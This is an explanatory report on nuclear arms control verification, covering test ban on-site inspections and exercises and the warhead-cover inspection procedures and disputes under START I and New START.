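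Suspicion does not reliably lead to a penalty either. Under the test ban treaty, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to act against a violation, four more votes than it needs to send inspectors. Members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after it failed to correct its declarations, but they took no such measures against Russia after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain. The British government had demanded an explanation, and Russia had denied having anything left to declare. Britain and its allies instead imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats outside the treaty.

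The objection also matters less for some sizes of explosion. The Academy estimates that a state that wanted to be 90 percent confident of escaping the seismic network would have to keep its test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. (The organisation's head gives a higher figure, 500 tonnes, because his is for explosions the network can be expected to detect.) Inspectors are highly likely to find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. Below that size, the network may not detect the explosion, and even a team with full access might find nothing. The right to refuse access therefore matters most for explosions large enough to cause suspicion but too ambiguous to identify from a distance.

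The objection does show that a determined host can deprive inspectors of proof, but that does not mean the host can count on escaping blame, because it would have to explain the original signal and then defend its refusal. Rejecting the treaty also did not get the United States better access, because no state has a right to inspect another under the treaty until it takes effect.

### What inspectors may collect and keep

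The treaty leaves many practical questions to an Operational Manual, which a committee of member states called Working Group B has been drafting since 2001. Ichimasa's *CTBT On-Site Inspection*, an analysis from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, reports that the committee took more than five years to complete the first reading. A test version from 2006 ran to 171 pages. Under Article II, the conference of member states approves the manual at its first session, so the manual will remain a draft until the treaty is in force. The manual is not part of the treaty, so it cannot take away the host's final say.

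One of the hardest questions for the drafters is which data are relevant. The host may protect information unrelated to a nuclear explosion, but inspectors often cannot tell what is unrelated until they have examined it. Ichimasa gives the example of ballistic missile silos inside the inspection area. The host will try to keep the team away because silos have nothing to do with testing, but the team will ask for access to confirm this, which requires learning something about the silos.

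His solution is to let the team collect the information and then control who sees it. The host would assign each item to one of three classes. The lowest, "OSI Limited", would hold relevant information that the Director-General could use in the inspection report, which goes to all member states. The two higher classes would hold irrelevant information, which would never leave the organisation without the host's consent. Inspectors could still read whatever they needed for their work, so a host could not stop an inspection by marking everything "Highly Protected". If the two sides disagreed about relevance, the material would stay locked up until the Director-General decided.

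This would fill a gap in the Protocol, which does not specify who settles such disputes. But it requires the host to trust an international office with secrets that have no bearing on the inspection. Ichimasa accepts that compensation for a leak would be practically impossible and that the organisation could do little more than find the culprit and lift that person's immunity. His scheme would also make a leak worse by moving leaked information to the lowest class, which supplies the report to member states, so a partial leak could reach everybody.

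A host with much to protect would probably prefer that inspectors never record irrelevant data. Restricting a detector's display in advance, which inspection experts call blinding, is meant to ensure this, but nobody can then go back to the full measurement if an unexpected question comes up. Sweeney (2011), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19*, records that Mohammad Zahmatkesh raised blinding, along with the checking of inspection equipment and software, at an expert meeting in Austria in 2011. The experts met to draft a list of permitted equipment, which also needs the approval of the first conference of member states. Their specifications for cameras and seismometers were fairly complete, but those for radiation surveys and radioactive samples, where blinding matters most, still needed considerable work.

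### The field exercises

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, held its first large inspection exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second in Jordan in 2014. It had planned to hold the third in Sri Lanka, as it announced in *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but the exercise began in Namibia in October 2026 instead. Smaller rehearsals came before the second and third exercises.

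The exercises before the one in Jordan show how the organisers stage a dispute. In April 2012 they rehearsed the launch of an inspection, mostly from a command post. Staff chose a team, prepared equipment and wrote an initial plan, while the exercise controllers simulated the Council's votes and supplied information about the inspected state. In September a team rehearsed arrival and departure. It handed over the inspection mandate, negotiated a logistics plan with people playing the inspected state, and consulted them about each field mission. The organisers used "free play", which let participants make their own decisions and deal with the consequences.

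The reviewers met in Vienna that autumn and, according to *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013), found considerable progress since Kazakhstan in logistics, administration and planning. Health and safety and the checking of equipment at the base needed more attention. The September team had also practised writing up its preliminary findings, but it had taken no measurements or samples, so this did not really test whether it could draw conclusions from evidence. The organisers left that to a third rehearsal, planned for May and June 2013, with 12 days of inspection work. The team was to choose its instruments by following the clues in the scenario instead of just demonstrating that they worked.

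Even the large exercise in Jordan was not going to cover a whole inspection, because the planners had already decided to leave out the full launch phase. Later exercises were considerably bigger. The figures for Hungary come from Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024), and those for Namibia come from Africanews, from Summers and Bramnik, and from the dates that CTBTO (2025) announced.

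| Exercise | Participants | Equipment (tonnes) | Inspection area (square kilometers) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | More than 90 | 65 | No measurements or sampling | 7 working days |
| Hungary, 2024 | More than 130 | Nearly 100 | 382 | 3 weeks |
| Namibia, 2026 | About 250 | About 150 | Up to 1,000 | 6 weeks |

In Hungary, 40 of the participants played inspectors, the treaty's normal maximum. The planners chose a mountainous area to make the search harder. In Namibia, the scenario is again a suspected secret test by a fictional state. The team was to enter through the port of Walvis Bay, set up its base in Swakopmund and search part of the coastal Erongo region, which has both natural and man-made features of interest to inspectors.

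The nuclear test verification exercise in Namibia can establish whether 150 tonnes of equipment arrive and work in a desert, and whether a team can turn thousands of readings into a sensible search. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it will prove whether the inspection system can deliver when it is needed, but that is too much to expect, because no nuclear test has taken place and the organisers choose the site and supply the evidence. A poster from a CTBTO conference, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), describes such artificiality as unavoidable.

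A more basic limitation is that the people playing the inspected state have nothing to lose. An army officer who lets inspectors into a real missile depot may reveal something that took years to develop, but a player's secrets are invented. A player can also refuse access without damaging the country's reputation or risking sanctions. Exercises can therefore improve the wording of requests and the routine of negotiation, but they cannot be used to estimate how often innocent and guilty governments would refuse, which determines how much a refusal counts as evidence.

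Test ban exercises could teach more about protecting secrets. In FT-34, the Americans used real weapons and had specialists list every classified fact that the inspectors could have learned. A test ban exercise could do something similar without real secrets if the organisers gave the host team a list of invented facts to protect and asked the inspectors afterwards what they had noticed.

### Voluntary visits to test sites

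Governments can let foreigners visit a test site before the treaty enters into force. Some visits would depend on a voluntary offer even afterwards, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. A state could not get an inspection merely because a rival had dug a new tunnel. Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden were among the countries that wanted to ban preparations as well, but France, Russia and the United States objected that such a ban would be too difficult and costly to verify.

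Satellite pictures show that Russia, China and the United States all maintain tunnels at their old test sites that they might be able to use again. Some pictures also show new buildings and drilling, which may be preparation for a test but may equally be maintenance or work on subcritical experiments. In these, scientists set off ordinary explosives around nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States interprets the treaty as allowing them.

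Chalmers and Wingo describe visits that dealt with this kind of uncertainty. In 2003 Russia invited the head of the CTBTO to Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, where he took a helicopter flight, heard an explanation of the subcritical experiments, and saw measurements showing that general radiation levels were low. In 2023 the United States received Robert Floyd, the organisation's current head, at its Nevada site and at three nuclear laboratories. Later that year it showed 13 independent experts around the Nevada facilities.

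The hosts of such visits choose what to show, and in Russia they may also have supplied the radiation detectors. Visitors can get a better idea of what a new building is for, but they cannot rule out a hidden test. More sensitive instruments would not necessarily help, because at an old test site they might detect traces of past explosions and reveal something about the design of the weapons, but nothing about current work.

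Visits could still help with later inspections. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that a state could explain which areas it would declare as restricted-access sites and let visitors look into them from the boundary. Other governments would then know in advance that, for example, a certain valley contains a missile base. If the state closed that valley during a later inspection, the closure would look less suspicious than one announced as the team approached. But the state would give up its right to keep the locations of those sites secret.

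A tour is unlikely to settle the American suspicion that Russia has carried out very small nuclear explosions since 1996, because such an explosion and a subcritical experiment can look the same from outside the tunnel. American officials have therefore proposed that each side monitor the other's experiments with radiation detectors, to confirm that no self-sustaining reaction takes place. The detectors would have to do this without revealing how the device works. In 2023 the United States said it was eager to work with Russia and China on measures of this kind. China might find a simpler visit easier to accept, and such a visit could achieve more there than in Russia, since the American complaint about China concerned its general secrecy more than any particular experiment.

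Visits can also make relations worse. As part of the exchange over biological weapons, Russian officials toured the drug company Pfizer's plants. Russian media afterwards claimed that Pfizer was producing biological weapons there. Britain had better results when it quietly questioned other countries about their chemical declarations, and some of these questions led to an invitation to see the plant concerned. Chalmers and Wingo attribute the difference partly to timing. Britain asked before anyone had made a public accusation, so the other government could correct a mistake without embarrassment and Britain could accept an explanation without appearing to back down.

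## How warheads were counted under covers in START I

Inspectors have only rehearsed the test ban treaty's access rules, but under START I they went to missile bases and looked at real warheads under covers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It was in force from 1994 to 2009, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took the Soviet Union's place. The crews at the bases had real secrets to protect, and each side complained that the other's covers hid too much. Russia doubted that its inspectors could check the American Trident II missile, and the United States had similar doubts about the Russian SS-25. Both disputes ended in written settlements that specified the covers' required dimensions to the centimeter.

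### A maximum for each type of missile

A missile's reentry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, sit in its front section, on top of the last stage. START I counted each reentry vehicle as one warhead, according to the American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. But the treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, rather than tracking how many each missile actually carried: eight to the submarine-launched Trident II, three to the Minuteman III, ten to the SS-18 and one to the SS-25. A hundred Trident II missiles therefore counted as 800 warheads toward the limit of 6,000, even if the navy had loaded only five on each. For a new type, the number was normally the largest that the owner had flight-tested.

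Inspectors therefore had to establish only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it, whereas the later New START treaty had them check the actual number, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. The START I rule let the owner keep the exact number of warheads secret, as well as the shape of the reentry vehicles. It also allowed bulkier covers. If a cover had room for only eight reentry vehicles, a Trident II passed whether it carried eight or five.

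### From choosing the missile to writing the report

Annex 3 of the treaty's Inspection Protocol, the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, sets out the procedure. The inspection team's leader chooses a missile, and from then until the viewing ends the host may not remove any reentry vehicle from it. If the missile is in a silo, the inspectors can use a satellite receiver to check that they are at the right silo, using the method in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*.

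The host's escorts then take the inspectors to a place within 50 meters of the silo, or farther away if both sides agree the view is better there. The inspectors may watch the silo's upper edge from the moment the door opens until the crew has prepared the front section or lifted it out. During that time, the escorts must show that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area holds a reentry vehicle. Without this rule, a host could remove an extra warhead from the missile before the count.

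The crew may prepare the front section in the silo, beside it, in a vehicle or at a separate site. The crew removes all or part of the missile's nose fairing, which the treaty confusingly calls a "shroud". They may do this out of the inspectors' sight, because an uncovered reentry vehicle would reveal its shape. In return, the inspectors can look through the vehicle or room beforehand, and at a separate site they can watch or seal the exits while the crew works. If the crew detaches the front section inside the silo and lifts it out, two inspectors may look down into the silo for up to a minute to check that all of it has been removed. On a submarine, the crew may work inside a temporary structure over the launch tube, which the inspectors examine before and after use.

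Before the viewing, the host may cover the reentry vehicles, the platform they stand on and other equipment. The annex requires only that the covers "shall not hamper inspectors" in establishing that the missile carries no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it, and does not require a separate cover for each one. Inspectors may look at all the covers beforehand but may measure only the hard ones.

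The inspectors then have up to 15 minutes to view the front section. An escort chooses the viewing spot, which must be within five meters and have a clear view. If an escort declares that an object is not a reentry vehicle, the host must demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. If the crew prepared the front section out of sight, the inspectors can then search the vehicle or site, including the space under the fairing, for reentry vehicles that the crew might have moved there.

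Finally, the team writes its report. For an SS-25, the inspectors answer yes or no on the form to whether the front section contains more reentry vehicles than the attributed number. For a Trident II, they enter the number they have confirmed. These entries became a problem when inspectors felt the covers kept them from answering.

### Early complaints about covers

The parties discussed such problems in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met in Geneva. American statements to the commission up to 2002 appear in a collection that begins with the U.S. Department of State's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995). In 1997 the United States described the steps it had taken to satisfy Russian inspectors of the Minuteman III. Crews had let them look at the lower part of the front section through openings in the vehicle and had lifted a safety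 screen around its base. At one team's request, escorts had also loosened the cords holding the soft covers, so that the cloth draped over the reentry vehicles and the inspectors could see that the covers were not hanging over empty space.

An empty cover would not have broken the limit of three, but a cover held well clear of the object beneath it might have hidden something larger than one reentry vehicle. The loose cloth therefore gave the Russians better evidence. It also revealed the approximate size and shape of an American reentry vehicle, a small part of the secret that the United States gave up to settle the count.

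After Russia questioned how a crew had prepared a Peacekeeper missile for viewing in April 1997, the United States gave its treaty partners a photograph of the arrangement and promised to present the missile the same way in future. Inspectors could then compare what they saw with the photograph. Because a photograph of the outside could not prove what was underneath, later settlements tried to do so with a live demonstration.

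Russia's SS-18 posed a different problem because inspectors saw twelve objects on a missile that was supposed to carry ten warheads. Russia declared that the two smaller objects were not reentry vehicles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003) describes how U.S. inspectors could check this. They viewed the front section for ten minutes, then left the room while the crew moved the two objects to a stand. They returned for five minutes to confirm that the objects on the stand were the same two. The crew then took the stand about 50 meters from the building, presumably to avoid radiation from the real warheads, and the inspectors used a radiation detector to check that the objects were not nuclear.

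If the objects passed, the inspectors wrote an asterisk in the report instead of "yes" or "no", with a note explaining what they had seen and measured. An object that gave off no radiation could still have been a reentry vehicle, because START I counted reentry vehicles whether or not they were nuclear. Russia therefore also affirmed that it had no non-nuclear warheads on its SS-18s and did not plan to have any.

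### The Trident II dispute

In August 1998 Russian newspapers reported that Moscow had accused the United States of breaking START I. The reported complaints, listed in the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*, included doubts about the number of warheads attributed to Trident II and an objection that the Americans would not allow inspections complete enough to verify how many the missiles carried. An American official declined to discuss the details but said the United States believed it was complying with the treaty.

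The main obstacle was the rigid cover that the Americans placed over the missile's front section. Russian inspectors could measure the cover beforehand, but once it was on the missile they could not tell whether there were eight reentry vehicles underneath or more. The idea of a demonstration dated from 2000 or earlier, according to a leaked American cable, US Mission Geneva's *Working Group Meeting on Russian-Proposed SS-25 RVOSI Procedures* (2005). The United States finally held the demonstration from 7 to 9 February 2005 at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. The crew lowered the cover onto a missile and showed that the distance between the top of the cover and the top of the third-stage motor was consistent. The Americans offered to measure that distance with a special device at later inspections, to confirm that the cover was sitting as it had at Kings Bay.

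The delegations spent much of 2005 arguing over the details. Another leaked cable, US Mission Geneva's *Working Group Meeting on Trident II Reentry Vehicle On-Site Inspections* (2005), records a meeting on 2 June at which the Americans answered a Russian question from two days earlier about whether the treaty's usual 3 percent tolerance would apply. The Americans said that it could not. Three percent of the 23-centimeter distance is about 0.7 centimeters, and their engineers wanted 3 centimeters, or about 13 percent, to allow for small differences in the missile, the cover and the device, and for the difficulty of measuring in the field. The effect of this larger margin on the count depends on how far an extra reentry vehicle would raise the cover, which the Americans did not explain at the meeting.

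They also disagreed about how many inspectors should watch the measurements. The Americans planned for two inspectors to watch two measurements. Colonel Fedorchenko of the Russian delegation objected that only two people on a team of ten could then be sure of the result. He wanted all ten to watch, or five pairs to each see a set of measurements. The Americans said that the structure over the launch tube had room for only two inspectors at a time. By 7 November the number of measurements was the last open question, according to US Mission Geneva's *Working Group Meeting on Trident RVOSI and Tridents in Containers* (2005). Russia first asked for two pairs of inspectors with two measurements each, then offered to accept one measurement per pair.

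That afternoon the Americans proposed that if a reading fell outside the tolerance, the crew would keep measuring until it got one inside. US Mission Geneva's *Heads of Delegation Meeting on Trident Issues, Castor-PK and Vandenberg* (2005) records Fedorchenko's reply that this might go on forever. The rule would also have weakened the test, since repeated measurements will sometimes produce a passing reading by luck. The Americans then suggested leaving the rule out because they were confident the problem would not arise, and Russia agreed.

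### The settlement of November 2005

In the agreed text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that its Trident II missiles carried no more than eight reentry vehicles and promised not to exceed eight while the treaty lasted. The United States delivered the statement in Geneva on 9 November, according to US Mission Geneva's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement* (2005).

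The new procedure starts after all the inspectors have had their 15 minutes of viewing. The team leader picks two pairs of inspectors, who enter the structure one pair at a time. Each pair may examine the measuring device and then watches the base's staff take one measurement from the top of the hard cover to the top of the third-stage motor. The benchmark is 23 centimeters for the type A configuration of the missile and 24 centimeters for type B. Each reading must be within 3 centimeters of the benchmark. If both readings pass, the inspectors average them, and the average must also be within 3 centimeters of the benchmark.

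Suppose the readings on a type A missile are 22 and 25 centimeters. They differ from the 23-centimeter benchmark by 1 and 2 centimeters, so both are acceptable. Their average is 23.5 centimeters, half a centimeter above the benchmark, and the missile passes. The table compares this case with two others.

| Readings (cm) | Difference from the benchmark of 23 (cm) | Average (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
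| 22 and 25 | 1 and 2 | 23.5 | Passes |
| 20 and 26 | 3 and 3 | 23 | Passes |
| 19 and 27 | 4 and 4 | Not calculated | Does not pass |

The limit on each reading matters because the readings of 19 and 27 would average exactly 23, although each is 4 centimeters away from it. The limit on the average adds nothing, because two readings within 3 centimeters of the benchmark always have an average within 3 centimeters of it. Under the rule, the two pairs of inspectors can also disagree by as much as 6 centimeters, as with the readings of 20 and 26.

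If the missile passes, the inspectors put an asterisk in the column for the confirmed number of warheads. A note elsewhere in the report states that the cover was placed on the missile as it was at Kings Bay and that the inspectors have therefore "indirectly confirmed" that there are no more than eight reentry vehicles. An asterisk is more accurate than an 8 because the inspectors have not counted eight objects. The statement does not specify what to do if the missile fails. In June the Americans had expected inspectors to record an ambiguity in that case, which Russia could raise in the commission.

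### The SS-25 dispute

The SS-25 missile carried one reentry vehicle and traveled on a truck. During inspections, Russian crews put a large, barrel-shaped cover over the reentry vehicle. The barrel's rings were more than 130 centimeters across, wide enough in principle for two objects up to about 65 centimeters wide to fit side by side. The Americans wanted better evidence that the cover hid only one reentry vehicle.

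Russia had withdrawn another solution, the "poke" proposal, but still offered a radiation detector called Karusel, which Fedorchenko said could count reentry vehicles from a distance. At the November 2005 meeting on the SS-25, the American delegation told him it was unclear what the detector would add. The two sides instead copied the Kings Bay approach. According to the cable from US Mission Geneva, Russia would choose the base for a demonstration and the Americans would choose the missile launcher. The crew would use the normal cover in one phase and a close-fitting cover, which the Americans compared to a sock, in another.

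The demonstration took place on 14 to 16 February 2006 at the Vypolzovo missile base. The settlement followed on 23 May 2007 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007). The statement lists four dimensions of the cover. The cover has rigid front and rear frames, each with an outer ring and spokes.

| Part of the cover | Measured at the demonstration (cm) | Margin of 5 percent (cm) |
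|---|---|---|
| Outside diameter of the front frame's outer ring | 134 | 6.7 |
| Outside diameter of the rear frame's outer ring | 132 | 6.6 |
| Smallest inside diameter of the rear frame's inner ring | 87 | 4.35 |
| Length of the assembled cover | 229 | 11.45 |

At each inspection, the American team measured every dimension twice before the crew put the cover on. The average of the two readings had to be within 5 percent of the demonstration's figure, but there was no limit on the individual readings. For the rear frame's inner ring, readings of 80 and 94 centimeters would have passed because they average 87, the demonstration's figure. The lack of a limit mattered less than it would have for Trident II, because the inspectors took the measurements themselves on parts lying in front of them.

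The 87-centimeter opening is the most informative of the four figures. Fedorchenko had explained that every reentry vehicle on these missiles was a cone of the same shape, so a ring of a given size would always come to rest at the same place on it. A ring that fits around one cone leaves no room for a second cone. But the crew could have shown the inspectors one frame and installed another, or taken the frame apart and widened it, so the settlement added a cable, a cord and three seals.

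First, the escorts threaded a wire cable through every part of the rear frame, so that nobody could take the frame apart without removing or cutting the cable. The inspectors checked the cable and joined its ends with their own seal. The escorts then wound a cord around one of the frame's spokes, and the inspectors put two seals on the cord's tied ends. These ends hung outside the cover, where the inspectors could see them throughout the 15-minute viewing. Afterwards the crew took off the cover and presented the rear frame again. If the cable, the cord and all three seals were intact, the frame on the missile during the viewing was the one the inspectors had measured. The inspectors then removed the seals, which were destroyed in front of them.

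If everything matched, the inspectors entered an asterisk instead of "yes" or "no" and added a note like the one for Trident II. The settlement would take effect 30 days after the first inspection that used the procedure, unless the United States had by then raised a problem from that inspection that had kept its inspectors from confirming the count.

### What "indirectly confirmed" means

Both settlements use the words "indirectly confirmed" because the inspectors measured the cover and drew a conclusion about the warheads from it. During an inspection, they could verify that the cover had the right dimensions and sat as it had at the demonstration. They relied on the demonstration for the claim that a cover of that size in that position left no room for more reentry vehicles than allowed. They also had to assume that the reentry vehicles underneath were the same kind as those in the demonstration.

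Finding the same 23-centimeter gap on another missile is strong evidence that it has no more than eight warheads if the demonstration showed that the cover could not go down that far over a ninth reentry vehicle. It would mean little if the demonstration showed only that one missile had eight warheads and that gap. The Trident II statement does not give the physical reasoning, so an inspector who had not been at Kings Bay had to rely on colleagues who had. Inspectors could follow more of the argument themselves for the SS-25, because they measured the ring's opening and could see why a second cone would not fit in it. They still had to trust Russia about where the ring sat. When an American asked to measure the distance between the two rings on the missile, Fedorchenko said that Russia did not envision that.

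His refusal probably protected the design. Anyone who knows the width of a cone at two points and the distance between them can calculate its taper. Russia let the Americans measure the rear frame's opening but planned to keep the front frame's opening covered at the demonstration. Inspectors checked only by eye that the front frame's spokes were longer. For Trident II, the new measurement gave the Russians the height of a cover above a rocket motor, which reveals very little about a reentry vehicle. The close-fitting cover at the SS-25 demonstration presumably showed more of the warhead's outline, but Russia had to allow this only once, before a small group of observers, and could go back to the barrel for routine inspections.

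The method was weakest at detecting changes under the cover. A country that developed much smaller reentry vehicles might have fitted more of them into the same space, and the measurements would still have matched. But it would have had to test the new arrangement in flight, and the parties exchanged data from their missile tests, so the other side would have had some chance of noticing.

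## Warhead covers in New START

The settlements for Trident II and the SS-25 let inspectors confirm that a missile carried no more than a fixed maximum of warheads. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, required an exact count. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and each reentry vehicle actually on a deployed missile counted as one. If the United States declared four reentry vehicles on a Trident II, a cover with room for only eight was no longer enough, because inspectors had to be able to tell four from five.

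The new rule removed a large overcount. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads in the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

The exact count also required the owners to tell inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, which had previously been secret. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government wrote for the Senate, explains that the treaty bars inspectors from making public what they learn unless both governments agree. This restriction still applies after they stop working as inspectors.

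### What a cover may hide

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* allows the host to cover the reentry vehicles, the platform they stand on and other equipment. The host must use "individual covers" that do not hamper inspectors in confirming that the number of reentry vehicles matches the number declared for that missile. START I did not require separate covers.

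| Kind of cover | Construction | What inspectors may do before the crew puts it on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Fixed shape, rigid throughout | View and measure it |
| Soft | No fixed shape; the only rigid part protects the tip of the reentry vehicle | View it in a way that shows its general shape |
| Combined | Rigid parts under a soft outer layer, with a fixed shape once assembled | View it assembled; measure its height and the diameter of its base |

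The host may also use a single hard cover for the whole front section if the cover has a separate cone for each reentry vehicle. This wording suited the US Navy, which, according to the American analysis, could keep using the one-piece cover that had caused the Trident II dispute. The annex does not explain how such a cover would work on a missile with fewer reentry vehicles than the cover has cones. The navy would presumably need a cover with the right number of cones, or a way to show inspectors that the extra cones were empty.

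A hard cone hides the outline that draped cloth would show, but inspectors can infer the maximum size of the object inside from the cone's outside dimensions.

A country must demonstrate a hard or combined cover at the first inspection where it uses one. Later teams can check whether a cover has the same dimensions as the one demonstrated. But the host has to show only the cover, whereas the demonstrations at Kings Bay and Vypolzovo also showed how the cover sat on a missile.

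### A Type One inspection

Each country could carry out ten Type One inspections a year, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. It could also carry out eight Type Two inspections, mostly of missiles and launchers that were in storage, under repair or out of service. Only Type One inspections included a count of the warheads on a missile.

A team of up to ten inspectors flies to one of two agreed airports in the host country. Within four hours of landing, its leader names the base to be inspected. The host must then freeze activity there within an hour, which means it may not take missiles away, open closed silos, or start adding or removing reentry vehicles. The host has the rest of a 24-hour period to bring the team to the base. If fewer than half of the missiles are present at a land-based missile base, or fewer than 30 percent at a submarine base, the leader may choose another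 base or go home without using up an inspection.

At the base, the escorts give the team leader a written statement of how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carries. The leader chooses one missile for the count only after receiving this statement, so the host has to commit to every number before it knows which one the inspectors will check.

This order makes a small sample useful. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on 40 of them, spread evenly among its bases. A team that picks a missile at random has a one in ten chance of choosing an overloaded one. Over ten inspections, the chance of finding at least one is about 65 percent. The country would run that risk every year for 40 extra warheads, less than 3 percent of the treaty limit. The calculation assumes that inspectors who choose an overloaded missile will notice the extra warhead,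 which depends on the covers.

At a silo, the team checks its position with a satellite receiver, as under START I. The reading must match the declared coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 meters from north to south. The host supplies the receiver, but the inspectors test it beforehand at known points and seal it in its case. The inspectors also read the missile's unique identifier, a permanent number applied by its owner.

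The crew then prepares the front section, and the inspectors view it under much the same rules as in START I, including the 15-minute limit on viewing. They count the covered reentry vehicles and compare the total with the number on the escorts' list. This part of the inspection has no overall time limit. The team has another 24 hours for the rest of its work at the base, unless some of its members have already done it.

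Finally, the team records its results in the inspection report. If the two sides cannot settle a question about an object, the inspectors can ask the host to photograph it. The inspectors may bring tape measures, flashlights and seals, but the host provides the camera and an escort takes the picture. Both sides agree on the angle beforehand, and the escort places a measuring stick against the object to show its size. The team leader and an escort sign the prints, which go into the report. Throughout the visit, inspectors may speak to the base's staff only through the escorts.

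### Proving that an object is not a warhead

A front section can also carry decoys or ballast. START I counted even non-nuclear reentry vehicles, but New START does not count non-nuclear objects on a missile that carries at least one nuclear warhead. A cheating host would therefore want to pass off a real warhead as ballast.

The team leader may ask for proof that any object the host declares non-nuclear really is, and the escorts must satisfy the inspectors. The host decides whether to use a radiation detector for this. If it does, the crew usually moves the object at least 50 meters from the front section. The crew may instead leave the object in place and either shield the detector from the warheads or move the warheads away.

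The detector counts neutrons, which plutonium gives off continuously. The annex sets out the test:

1. An escort takes two background readings at least 50 meters from the missile. Their average is *B*.
2. The inspectors calculate a comparison number, *B* + 4√*B*, and round it up to a whole number.
3. The inspectors choose a point on the object, and an escort places the detector where they specify, between 7 centimeters and 2 meters from the surface.
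4. The escort takes two readings there. If their average, rounded up, is no higher than the comparison number, the object counts as non-nuclear.

If the background average is 100 counts, its square root is 10 and the comparison number is 140. An object with an average reading of 118 passes. If the average is 145, the object does not pass, and the inspectors record that the reading was too high. Under the rule, this is not proof that the object is a warhead.

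The factor of four keeps false alarms rare. Radiation counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the average. The test compares two averages, each of two readings, and the typical chance difference between them is also √*B*. A harmless object therefore fails only if its average exceeds the background's by four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 tests.

The margin could also let a cheating host hide a weak source. With a background of 100 counts, a source that added 40 would escape detection about half the time. With a background of 400, a source that added 80 would escape as often. The escort chooses where to measure the background, so a host might pick a place with unusually high radiation. The annex limits this by requiring a new location if the average background is above 450 counts, unless both sides agree otherwise. At 450, the margin is about 85.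 Counting for longer helps inspectors, because four times the counting time quadruples the signal from the object but only doubles the margin.

The neutron test reveals little about an honest host's warheads, because the detector only has to examine objects that are not warheads. The detector counts neutrons but does not sort them by energy. Inspectors may sketch the object and estimate its size by eye, but may not measure it.

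In FT-34, hosts cheated by tampering with the laboratory's instruments. Under New START, the two countries may agree to use the host's detectors, but the inspecting party first receives a sample of each model and a description of how it works. Its specialists may then partly dismantle the detectors meant for inspections and seal them. If the inspecting party brings its own detectors, the host has similar rights to examine them, since a modified detector might record more than neutron counts.

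Before an inspection, the team checks that the detector works. If the detector belongs to the inspecting party, the check includes measuring a small neutron source of known strength. The detector's sensitivity must be within 15 percent of its laboratory value. If no detector works at the base, the inspection continues without one, and the escorts have to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

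### The ratification debate of 2010

In the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a working group of critics argued that the negotiators should have limited the size of covers. The group cited a 2005 report in which the State Department said some Russian covers were too large to meet START I's requirements. That evidence was partly out of date, because the two countries had settled the SS-25 dispute in 2007.

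The critics were right, though, that New START leaves a gap. Its annex lets inspectors measure a hard cover but sets no maximum size, whereas the SS-25 settlement listed the dimensions a cover should have. An inspector who finds that a cone is 90 centimeters wide at the base has to judge, without knowing the width of a reentry vehicle, whether two could fit inside. The team can complain under the general rule against hampering the count, but it has no size limit to cite.

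In objecting to the radiation test, the working group wrongly claimed that New START had dropped the requirement to prove that extra objects were not nuclear reentry vehicles. The annex requires the escorts to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. The group also warned that neutron detectors might miss warheads made with highly enriched uranium. Its evidence was a government report on radiation portals, a different kind of equipment, but the physics supports the warning because highly enriched uranium gives off far fewer neutrons than plutonium. A low reading is good evidence that an object contains no plutonium, but much weaker evidence that it contains no uranium. This loophole would help only a country that had a missile warhead without plutonium.

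Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether there would be enough inspections. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists answered that each Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one to check declared data and one to count warheads. On that basis, ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections were equivalent to 28 START I inspections. Inspectors also had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with about 70 in Russia and other former Soviet states under START I.

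This answer is fair for checks of declared data. As for warheads, inspectors could still count them on only ten missiles a year, but each count now verified a specific declaration.

The Heritage Foundation group also complained that the host now had 24 hours to prepare for inspectors, up from nine. The freeze on moving missiles and reentry vehicles covers most of that time, but inspectors cannot check that the host is obeying it until they arrive. To exploit the delay, the host would have to unload every overloaded missile at the base, because it would not know which one the inspectors would pick. It could instead give the inspectors true figures when they arrived, but those might not match the totals it had to declare for each base twice a year.

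Finally, the critics objected to the loss of data from missile flight tests. Under START I, each country had shared data from every test, but New START required it for at most five a year. The missing data might have revealed reentry vehicles small enough to fit two under one cone. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that START I had needed the data to work out how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile, and that New START could do without it because inspectors checked the actual number. This argument depends on inspectors being able to count accurately through the covers, but the Union did not address the criticism of covers.

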